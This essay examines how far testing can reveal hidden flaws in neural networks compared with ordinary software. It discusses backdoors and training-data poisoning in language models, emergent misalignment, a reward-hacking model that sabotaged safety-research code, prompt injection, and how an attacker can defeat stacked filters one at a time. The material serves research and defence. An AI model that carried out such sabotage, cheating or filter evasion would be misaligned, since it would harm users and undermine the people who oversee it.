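Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept. Developers normally start with random numbers and then adjust them all in training, and nobody had shown that the cosine backdoor would still work after such training. A bank could also make a backdoor useless without detecting it, by averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each application. A small change to an application could then no longer reverse the decision, but the defense fails if the backdoor uses larger changes than the bank expected.

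The proofs require someone to choose a secret key and build the network around it, so they don't show that accidental flaws are undetectable. Classifiers also have natural weaknesses to small changes in their inputs, but anyone may be able to find and exploit those without a key. Natural weaknesses also typically need larger changes, of size about √*d* for an input of *d* numbers, while the cosine backdoor needs only *d* to some small power. With a million numbers and a power of 0.1, that is about 1,000 compared with 4. An accidental flaw may still be so rare that it is practically impossible to find, as in Yudkowsky's kilobyte program, but nobody has designed it to defeat every efficient search.

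Even attackers can't hide a backdoor this way if they can influence a model only through the labels in its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who add examples that teach a model to misbehave when its input fits a secret rule. If the model can learn the rule from a thousand examples, a defender with a thousand correctly labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the rule equally well. The attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

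The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already has examples that trigger the backdoor. It therefore applies after someone has discovered an attack or testers have found the trigger by chance. A defender who has never seen the model misbehave has no such examples to train on.

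## Do neural networks hide flaws the way programs do?

Quintin Pope objected to borrowing from computer security partly because training has no adversary. He also argued that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a program, a cipher or a rocket, so people who know those systems well shouldn't trust their instincts about networks. If he is right, we may learn little about language models from the SACK bug's 27 years in OpenBSD.

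### Five changes that a network tolerates

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, often several dozen, and Pope noted that swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm. Swapping two steps of a security protocol, however, can make it insecure. For example, a website should add some random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people who choose the same password get different hashes. If a programmer hashes the password first and then adds the salt, a thief can ignore the salt and see which hashes match.

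Developers can also do arithmetic on whole models. They train a model a little further on one task, then subtract the old parameters from the new ones to get what researchers call a task vector. Adding this vector to the original model gives it the skill, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues made a vector from toxic text and subtracted it from GPT-2, an early language model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting one program's file from another's in the same way would produce a file that doesn't run.

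Researchers can even join the first half of one network to the second half of another that was trained separately. This works without retraining if both halves describe each input by its similarity to the same reference examples. By contrast, encrypting a message with the first half of one cipher's steps and the second half of another's would produce text that neither cipher can decrypt.

Pope's last two examples are about scaling. Larger models learn faster and are often more robust, whereas larger programs usually have more bugs. Engineers can also double a model's size or its training data without adjusting anything else, and the result usually works, but a rocket with twice the fuel and no other changes would probably explode.

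Researchers have tested the claim about layers most closely, and it mostly holds. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) reported that swapping neighbouring layers of BERT, an early Google language model, had little effect, though swapping layers further apart generally did more harm. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbours in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic.

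Lad and colleagues suspect that this robustness comes partly from residual connections. Each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so if one layer is missing, the layers after it still receive what the layers before it added.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried rougher changes on a 32-layer version of Llama 2. When they skipped some of the middle layers, or ran them in reverse or random order, test scores fell gradually, with the largest drops in mathematics and reasoning. When they replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, scores soon fell to the level of guessing. The middle layers therefore have different functions, even though their order matters surprisingly little.

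Programs are less fragile than Pope's examples suggest. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Eric Schulte and colleagues made random changes to the code of 22 programs, and over 30% of the changes didn't cause any test to fail.

A bigger problem for Pope's argument is that all his examples involve changing the network or its training, while a test changes only the input. KataGo, also a neural network, played at a superhuman level until an attacker lured it into building a ring. It might have played nearly as well with two of its layers swapped, but it would still have had a flaw that ordinary games didn't reveal.

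### Average damage and worst damage

The experiments with layers mostly report averages, which can hide rare failures. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured how much a model's predictions changed when one layer replaced another, on a scale where zero means no change. For the most similar pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium, the change averaged 0.036 over 100 prompts but reached 0.25 on the worst prompt. For another of the ten most similar pairs, the average was 0.042 and the worst was 1.00, about 24 times the average.

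Garcia points out that two layers may compute different functions that happen to agree on typical inputs. A strict comparison would need the worst result over every possible input, which nobody can compute. So even the evidence that layers are interchangeable comes from a sample of prompts, and it has the same limits as any other passed test. The choice of similarity test also matters. Removing three layers from the model Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 24% when Garcia chose the layers using one test and by 10% when Garcia used another.

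One reader who agreed with Pope wrote that flipping one bit in a program will probably crash it, while removing random parameters from a language model does very little. That is usually true, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one particular parameter out of billions can destroy a model's ability to write.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed this in five models. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,024. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens, so the damaged model was in effect guessing among tens of thousands. In five other models, removing the largest parameters had no measurable effect. Those models may have no such critical parameter, or size may be a poor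 way to find it.

The damaged OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on a set of science questions, down from 73.3% before the damage. Guessing would have scored about 25%, because each question had four possible answers. A model that can barely write may still give the right answer the highest probability of the four. Developers who used only this test would have thought the model was slightly weaker.

Random damage can also occasionally be catastrophic. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 of the bits storing a small model's parameters. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 of them (5.2%) pushed its perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. The researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit. Someone who ran only ten trials would have had a 59% chance of seeing no collapse, and might have concluded that random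 bit flips can't cause one in a network with so many parameters.

A neural network's tolerance of damage can make its flaws harder to notice. A C program that writes to an invalid address often crashes, so the tester knows something is wrong. A network with a comparable defect usually returns an answer that looks normal.

### Does size help?

Whether larger models are more robust, as Pope claims, depends on what they have to withstand. Lad and colleagues found that removing a layer does less harm to models with more layers. Larger models also tend to make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs.

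Nikolaus Howe and colleagues compared language models of many sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* and found that, without specific safety training, larger models did not consistently resist attacks better. Larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it, but training them took more computation overall. Attackers who used more computation succeeded more often, whether or not the model had been trained to resist them. Attack was improving faster than defence at every size tested, though Howe and colleagues thought large models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

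Training larger models on more text doesn't reliably dilute bad data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple backdoor, which made models produce gibberish, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The result may not hold for more complicated behaviour.

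If a larger model fails less often on ordinary inputs, its users benefit, but testers have a harder time finding the remaining failures.

### No specification and no line to fix

A programmer could write down what the kettle shop's checkout should do. The quantity must be at least one, and the charge must equal the price times the quantity. A tester could then check any order automatically. But nobody can write down the right reply to every message a chatbot might get.

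Most ordinary programs have no complete specification either, but they share some rules that don't need one, such as never writing outside their allocated memory. AddressSanitizer can check that rule in any C program. No such general rule exists for a language model's text. Any string of tokens is a possible output, and whether it is a good one depends on what the user needed.

Developers can get part of a specification from the prompt, the written instructions they give a model for a particular job. *PromptPex* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract rules for inputs and outputs from a prompt and turn them into tests. The tool is useful, but if the model misreads the prompt, the tests will contain the same mistake. The paper also notes that prompts are easy to change, that the effects of a change are harder to predict than in ordinary code, and that the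 result depends on which model interprets the prompt.

Networks are also harder to repair than programs, because they have no faulty line of code to correct. Training only the parameters that matter most didn't work when Subramanian and colleagues tried it. They trained a smaller OLMo model on science questions and let only its largest parameters change, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Its accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Letting the neighbouring parameters change as well didn't help.

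Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64%. A small coordinated change spread across whole layers raised it to 67%. This training taught the model a task rather than repairing a fault, so the results are only indirect evidence about repair. Still, several quite different sets of changes improved the answers, and the parameters that seemed most important were the wrong ones to adjust.

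### Narrow training, broad changes

Training a language model on a narrow task can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In ordinary software, a programmer who repairs a shop's checkout page doesn't expect the product descriptions to turn hostile.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security vulnerability without disclosing it. None of the examples mentioned ethics or AI. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or recommended something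 dangerous to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

The insecure code alone didn't cause the change. In a control experiment, the training examples had the assistant give the same code, but the user had asked for insecure examples for a security class, and the trained model stayed well behaved. One explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant harming people who trusted it, and the model learned to act like that assistant in general.

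Others have produced the same effect with less unusual data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks that the company had used in real training. The researchers hadn't trained it to do anything worse, but when they asked it to work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

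These results both help and hinder attempts to infer a model's untested behaviour from its tested behaviour. They help because, if a model's behaviour in different areas changes together, a test in one area is evidence about the others. A tester who asked the insecure-code model fourteen of Betley's questions would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, so a test of general conversation would probably have exposed a model whose fault was in the code it wrote. In the kettle shop's software, by contrast, testing the contact page would never expose the fault in the checkout.

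But developers often test only what they meant to change. A company that trains a model on medical questions will probably check its medical answers but may not think to ask it about ruling the world.

The spread of bad behaviour can also be hidden. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the user's message. The model gave misaligned answers to their questions about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A test of a thousand answers without the marker would therefore have had at least a 37% chance of finding no misaligned answers, while five answers with the marker would almost certainly have included at least one.

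Repairs spread just as unevenly. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could undo the effect. In Anthropic's study, however, ordinary safety training on conversations made the cheating model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested the repair only in conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

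Changing how training described the cheating worked better in Anthropic's study. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the model cheated just as much but became far less misaligned elsewhere. As with Betley's security class, the same actions had very different side effects depending on the context in which the model learned them. People can explain this after the fact, but no theory yet reliably predicts how far a particular change will spread.

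### The complaint about analogies

Pope thinks most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is strange enough to need its own intuitions. He compares it to quantum mechanics, where picturing waves or bouncing balls misleads people. He adds that nobody would raise children with a security professional's suspicion, and he thinks raising children is the more relevant experience.

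Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more general complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the chapter with the book's main argument, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but find effectively no empirical research to support the claim that current methods produce alien motives. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about present systems, so that evidence could count against it, rather than for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence exists.

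Barnett and colleagues also cite everyday use as evidence against hidden malice in AI. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never occurred in training, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. A co-worker who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison his colleagues, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence, and Barnett and colleagues think hidden malice in AI deserves the same treatment.

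The cookie example is also an analogy, and it is convincing because long experience with co-workers has taught us that almost none of them are poisoners. A new kind of AI system has a much shorter record, and people disagree about how far the record of earlier models applies to it.

Daily use still provides evidence. If a hundred million ordinary conversations included no failures of a particular kind, the rule of three would support a failure rate below three in a hundred million. But this works only for failures that users would recognise, and many ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic update. It also does not cover situations that are still rare, such as an agent controlling a company's servers.

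The five-step argument is easier to defend against the complaint than the book is, because it does not depend on any likeness between neural networks and code. It assumes that a system has behaviours nobody has tried and that some of them could be flaws. It also predicts that people who search well-tested models with new methods will keep finding serious flaws, so it would count against the argument if skilled testers using such methods repeatedly found nothing.

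However, the mere possibility of flaws shows only that a pass can't rule them out below the limit of 3/*n*. Claiming that a model *probably* has serious hidden flaws requires a record of how often similar systems turned out to have them. elspood took that record from twenty years of insecure programs, and Pope's differences are a good reason to distrust that step. We can't use the lifetimes of software vulnerabilities to predict how long a language model's bad habit will go unnoticed. Flaws found in networks themselves, such as KataGo's rings and GPT-4o's flattery, provide a better record, but it is short and consists largely of cases that people chose because something went wrong.

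Because of these differences, testing a few behaviours can teach us more about a network than about a program. Testing one order in the kettle shop reveals nothing about orders that take another path through the code. Networks generalise, so a safe answer to one question about drug doses is some evidence about thousands of similar questions. But people can't tell in advance which questions are similar enough for that evidence to apply. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful question can change a model's failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

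Barnett and colleagues also expect people to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing it, watching for problems and correcting them. They credit this process with making models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Their expectation is reasonable for common failures, which show up soon and which people can survive. For rare failures, it depends on whether the first one is bad enough to prevent a second attempt. Barnett and colleagues think there will be a long period in which AI systems can resist control only in some circumstances, so developers will have time to learn from smaller accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive test to come only once. Evidence from software or from the structure of networks can't settle which of them is right.

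Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different assumption, that safety is a property of the model, in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, and the dangerous part of a phishing email is often the link or attachment that the thief adds later. Even a flawless model could write that email, so passing every test would not show that a model was safe to use. A model with a known flaw might also be safe enough in a product where the flaw can't cause harm. On their view, judging whether an AI system is safe requires examining what it is connected to and who is using it, as well as the model.

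## What does software security rely on besides testing, and does it carry over to AI?

Tests miss flaws, so security engineers also use methods that don't depend on somebody trying the right input. They prove small programs correct, design systems so that certain mistakes can't happen, combine several kinds of evidence, and pay outsiders to report remaining flaws. AI developers have started to borrow these methods, which so far work better on the ordinary software around a model than on the model itself.

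### Proving a program correct

In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a small program that takes two integers, *x* and *y*. If *x* is less than *y*, it divides *x* by *y*; otherwise it divides *y* by *x*. Testing it with 4 and 2, then 8 and 16, runs every line without an error. But the program divides by zero if one number is 0 and the other is −1.

Someone trying to prove that the program never divides by zero would reason about all the numbers at once. In the first case, they know only that *x* is less than *y*, and they can't show that *y* isn't zero, because *x* could be −1 and *y* could be 0. The proof fails at the place where the programmer forgot a check. Once the programmer adds it, the proof covers every pair of numbers. Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers would take nearly 600 years at a billion pairs a second.

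Formal verification proves that a whole program meets a written specification, with a computer checking each step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C, except the roughly 1,200 that start the system, always do what the specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools, compared with about two and a half to design and write the kernel.

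Proving that the C code matched its detailed design uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of these. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable.

The seL4 project reports that since 2009 its verified code has had no known defects of the kind the proof rules out. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The project is describing its own work, but the contrast is good evidence, because the same people tested and used both kinds of code.

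The compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the programs it produces behave like the source code they came from. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the correct output beforehand.

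"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. In CompCert, a compiler partly proved correct, the tests found six wrong translations in the part that reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor, though the next tool in the chain caught the bad output. In the middle part, which rearranges a program to make it faster, the tests found no wrong translations in six years of processor time. This result is unusually convincing because the same tests had found such bugs in every other compiler.

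Later Csmith runs found cases that CompCert's programmers had left out, according to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. In those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error, which is inconvenient but safer than a wrong translation.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent when messages get lost. They found 16:

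- eleven in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- three in the verification tools, two of which could make a tool accept an incorrect program;
- two in the specifications.

One system's proof assumed a reliable network, but its connecting code could deliver messages twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. They also used the proofs to decide where to concentrate their tests, building a toolkit that tests only the proofs' assumptions and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

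A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust slows a plane on the runway but must never come on in the air, so the designers had the software disable it unless the wheels were turning. The runway was wet and the wheels slid without turning, so reverse thrust stayed disabled and the plane ran off the end. The software met its stated requirement, so a proof that it did would have succeeded.

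elspood points out in *Security Mindset* that the halting problem, a theorem that no single method can decide for every program whether it will ever finish, puts a certain standard of proof out of reach. But people can still prove things about one program that they designed with the proof in mind. Klein and colleagues avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, limited the proof to machines with one processor, and proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

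Their experience with later changes to the kernel is more discouraging for AI. One change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions used throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to verify. Retraining a neural network can alter nearly all of its parameters.

### Proofs about AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, and that tests alone can't provide them. They point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. They propose using a world model to describe mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to produce a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

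Suppose an AI system chooses how much of a drug a pump gives a patient every 12 hours. The specification says the patient must never have more than 100 mg in the body. The world model says that every patient gets rid of at least half the drug in 12 hours. If no dose is larger than *D*, the amount in the body just after a dose is at most

*D* + *D*/2 + *D*/4 + … = 2*D*,

so a pump that refuses any dose above 50 mg always meets the specification. The proof holds for every dose the AI might request, so nobody has to understand how the AI chooses.

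A patient with failing kidneys might take 24 hours to clear half the drug. About 71% would then remain at the next dose, and repeated doses of 50 mg would build up to about 170 mg. The proof contains no error, but its world model is wrong for this patient.

Andrew Dickson raised this kind of objection to such proposals in 2024. He argued that a proof is about symbols and gives a strong guarantee about the physical world only if someone has an accurate enough model of it. He thought the parts of the world relevant to the dangers that worry people most, such as new biological weapons, were too complicated to model and measure that well.

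Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of this difficulty and suggest using many world models at once and making them deliberately pessimistic. For the pump, that could mean assuming the slowest kidneys on record and lowering the limit on each dose. This works when people know what to be pessimistic about, but a model pessimistic enough to cover everything an AI might persuade someone to do would probably rule out letting the AI say anything.

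About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. Bridge engineers have good theories of steel and loads, but nobody has a comparable theory of what training produces in a language model.

Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, most often that no small change to one particular picture will alter a network's answer. A verifier starts with a range for each pixel, such as 0.50 to 0.52, and calculates the range each later number in the network could fall in. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the answer can't change.

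These ranges tend to become too wide. If two neurons both calculate the same number *x*, their difference is always zero. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range, say 0 to 1, has to allow for any difference from −1 to 1, and this overestimate grows from layer to layer. A more exact method checks each combination of on and off neurons separately. If 50 neurons could be either on or off, there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

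Verifiers that combine such methods can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but language models have billions. A proof for one picture also covers only pictures very close to it. If a verifier succeeds on 1,000 pictures chosen at random, its users still need the rule of three to conclude that it would fail on fewer than three pictures in a thousand. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful reply that a verifier could use in place of "stop sign".

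Proofs are more promising for the software that confines an AI system. Klein and colleagues' proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on the kernel, including faulty and malicious behaviour. One of those programs could be an AI agent, and the kernel would keep it out of other programs' memory without anyone having to understand the agent's parameters.

Such a barrier would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents got out, but it depends on many conditions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. It doesn't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes. People also have to set the permissions correctly. An agent allowed to send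 email can send a harmful message without getting past any barrier.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop types JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, into the box for delivery notes. When an employee opens the order, the browser can't distinguish the note from the page's own code, so it runs the customer's program, which can do anything the employee can do on the site.

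elspood tested one organisation's website every year and reported this kind of flaw in the same form each time. The staff responded by writing a filter that recognised the latest attack. The next year elspood changed the attack and got through, and the staff made the filter more complicated.

The right repair was to encode the text before displaying it. The page replaces any character that has a special meaning in code with a harmless equivalent, so the browser shows the employee the note as plain text. Encoding works on attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't need to recognise them. elspood adds that the filters weren't a complete waste, because the industry needed to see many attacks before it understood the correct repair.

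After years of looking, elspood found ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. If 80% of the million bugs in Anderson's example were removed, Paddy would find one every five years instead of one a year. Brian would have five years to find the same bug first, but his chance of doing so would still be only about 5%.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java remove a class of flaw in the same way. They don't let ordinary code write outside the memory set aside for it. If FFmpeg's decoder had been written in such a language, it might still have stopped on a video with 65,536 slices, but it would not have overwritten other data.

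These languages allow exceptions to their checks, because some programs have to work with raw memory. One such program is a virtual machine monitor, which lets several customers of a cloud company share a computer and keeps them apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in a monitor written in a memory-safe language, in an operation that the programmers had exempted from the checks. A customer could use the error to write into the shared computer's memory. Crashing the computer this way would be easy, but the model couldn't turn the error into a full takeover. Memory-safe languages still help reviewers, who can look for memory errors mainly in the exempted parts.

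The closest parallel in AI to the malicious delivery note is prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or an email and an AI agent that reads it for a user carries it out. A language model receives its instructions and the text it should work on as one sequence of tokens, and no known encoding guarantees that it will treat part of that sequence only as text. Developers can train a model to ignore hidden instructions or add a filter that looks for them, but both defenses depend on examples of attacks, as the website's filter did. KataGo's developer had the same problem with rings, when new attacks worked against a program trained on the old ones.

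Developers can remove this class of flaw from parts of a system by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can't send messages can't email a user's files to a thief, whatever it reads. A company can also have one model read untrusted pages without access to any tools, and another act on the user's request without seeing those pages. Ordinary code would pass only simple facts between them, such as a date or a price. An attacker could still supply a false price, but couldn't make the agent take an entirely different kind of action.

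This design makes the agent less useful. People want an agent that can read an unexpected email and work out what to do about it, and an agent built this way can't. elspood makes a similar point about AI research, where taking capabilities away from programmers would probably conflict with the work they want to do.

There is no obvious capability a developer could remove to prevent flattery or deception. A web page never needs to run code from a delivery note, but a chatbot has to be able to agree with people, and the same sentence can be honest agreement in one conversation and flattery in another. Leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data comes closer to removing a class of flaw, but a capable model may infer some of the missing information, or a user may supply it.

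### Several kinds of evidence

Certifiers often approve software because its developers followed an approved process and did a certain amount of testing. Jackson wants developers to show directly that the system has the properties that matter. An online shop may show the wrong advertisements or lose a customer's basket, but it must never charge the wrong amount, so its developers should concentrate on showing that it charges correctly.

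Jackson calls such an argument a dependability case, which is much the same as a safety case. An independent reviewer should be able to check it with far less effort than the developers spent building it. The developers have to state every assumption they don't justify. Their reasoning also has to be valid, so they can't assume without good reason that parts of the system fail independently.

When combining evidence, it is easy to treat two checks as independent even though they miss the same flaws. Suppose a company tests a model's behaviour and also examines its internal activity, and each check misses 40% of flawed models but passes every sound one. If the model starts with a 50% chance of being flawed, passing one check lowers that chance to 29%. If the two checks miss flaws independently, both miss only 16% of flawed models, and passing both lowers the chance to 14%. If they miss the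 same models, the chance stays at 29% after the second pass.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards in a running system. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two parts fail independently, each once in *n* times, both fail once in *n*² times. Suppose a chatbot has one filter for requests and another for answers, and each misses 1% of harmful conversations. If the misses are independent, one harmful conversation in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of each filter's misses are conversations in a language that neither can handle, about one in 200 does, 50 times as many.

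How often safeguards fail together depends on how different they are. Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program often failed on the same inputs. By contrast, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in parts that work on an internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. A company that uses a copy of its model to monitor the original has much less reason to expect the two to fail independently, since both learned from the same text.

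Independent layers protect much less if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose two filters each let through one random wording in a thousand. An attacker who has to get past both at once needs about a million attempts. If the system's response reveals which filter blocked a message, the attacker needs about a thousand attempts to find a phrase that gets past the first filter, then about a thousand more to get past the second by keeping that phrase and varying the rest of the message. That is about 2,000 attempts, if the phrase still works when the rest of the message changes. Giving the same refusal whichever filter blocked the message makes this harder.

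DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented attempt at one for a large language model. Outside reviewers found that its argument was circular, because it relied on the model being unable to cheat on the tests meant to show that it couldn't. The published case was still useful because it let outsiders find this flaw.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a case can't rest mainly on tests of the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet and each round of training changes the current one. It would have to rest mostly on evidence about the model's surroundings, such as which networks the agents can reach during training, who is watching them and how fast someone can stop the run. Engineers have more experience assessing those things than assessing a model's goals. Jackson would also favour starting early,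 because he thinks it is nearly impossible to construct a case after the system is complete, while developers who begin with the case can choose a design that makes the argument easier.

But a company that both writes and judges its own case has a strong incentive to accept it. Jackson's requirement that an independent reviewer be able to check the argument matters more for AI than for most software, because few people outside the company can examine the model.

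### Rewards for flaws found after release

Software companies expect some flaws in the software they release, and many pay outsiders to find them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. For bugs its models find, Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus another 45. The deadline pushes the developer to make the repair, and the delay gives users time to install it before criminals read about the flaw.

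Google paid researchers $12 million for such reports in a single year, according to Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. But someone has to read all the reports, including the invalid ones. The security company Sophos says that its own programme, like many others, has always had a fairly low proportion of valid reports, and that AI has made this much worse. The developer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards in January 2026 after complaining about worthless AI-written reports.

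Longpre, who wants a similar system for AI, thinks companies can't find enough flaws alone. About a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in many languages that a company's testers may not speak fluently. Yet a person who finds a flaw in a model often has no legal protection, no obvious place to report it and no prospect of a reward. Some people say nothing, some email one company, and others post the flaw on social media.

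Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form and a system that sends each report to everyone it concerns. Sharing reports this way matters more for AI than for most software, because one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) may work on models from several companies, and telling only one of them leaves the others exposed.

Some AI companies do offer rewards. A critique published in June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares their terms:

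| Programme | What it rewards | Reward | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public | Agents that strangers can hijack, or that take harmful actions | $250 on average over three months | No jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | One jailbreak that gets answers to five set questions | $25,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement; open for about three months |
| Anthropic | New jailbreaks that work on a wide range of set biological questions | Up to $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a confidentiality agreement |
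| Google | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of models | Up to $20,000 | No jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text |

At the time of the critique, OpenAI's public programme had rewarded only six reports. The critique says the programme started in July 2025, but OpenAI (2026) announced it on 25 March 2026, so the six rewards may have come in little more than two months. According to the critique, the most likely reason for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it may also be that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its terms narrowly. Without a list of accepted and rejected reports, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

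elspood suggests that a large reward nobody claims is some evidence that there is nothing to find. By Bayes' rule, that depends on how likely someone would have been to find the flaw and claim the money. A reward of $250 gives a skilled person little reason to spend a month searching, so a lack of claims says little about flaws that take a month to find.

For reports of agent hijacking, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. The critique treats this as a rule for the whole programme, which it isn't, but its objection that the threshold is far too strict is a good one for hijacking. An attack that works one time in ten has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once if it is tried once on each of 30 users. OpenAI needs some protection against reports of flukes, but it could instead ask for the number of successes in 50 attempts and base the reward on that.

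People also disagree about what counts as a flaw in an AI model. Hardly anyone disputes that the kettle shop has a vulnerability if a stranger can read its customer records. But if a chatbot explains how a poison works, the answer may be a serious danger or something the user could have found in a library. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information. The biology programmes avoid most of the argument by fixing the questions in advance, which gives them a clear oracle, but only for a few questions.

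Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) suggests open contests in which a panel of judges decides what deserves a prize, and private invitations for trusted people to test a company's internal systems. Judges could reward kinds of failure that nobody had listed in advance. But a researcher who can't predict their decision may not want to spend months on the work. The critique recommends that companies publish more examples of what they accept.

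Repairs can reach users faster in AI than in ordinary software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But retraining repairs faults imprecisely, and a company that has released a model for download can't make people replace their copies.

Disclosure also does little good if the first failure causes irreversible harm. A patch doesn't return stolen records, and repairing a model would not undo an epidemic someone had started with its help. Companies can therefore rely on finding flaws after release only if they could tolerate the harm a flaw does before someone reports it.

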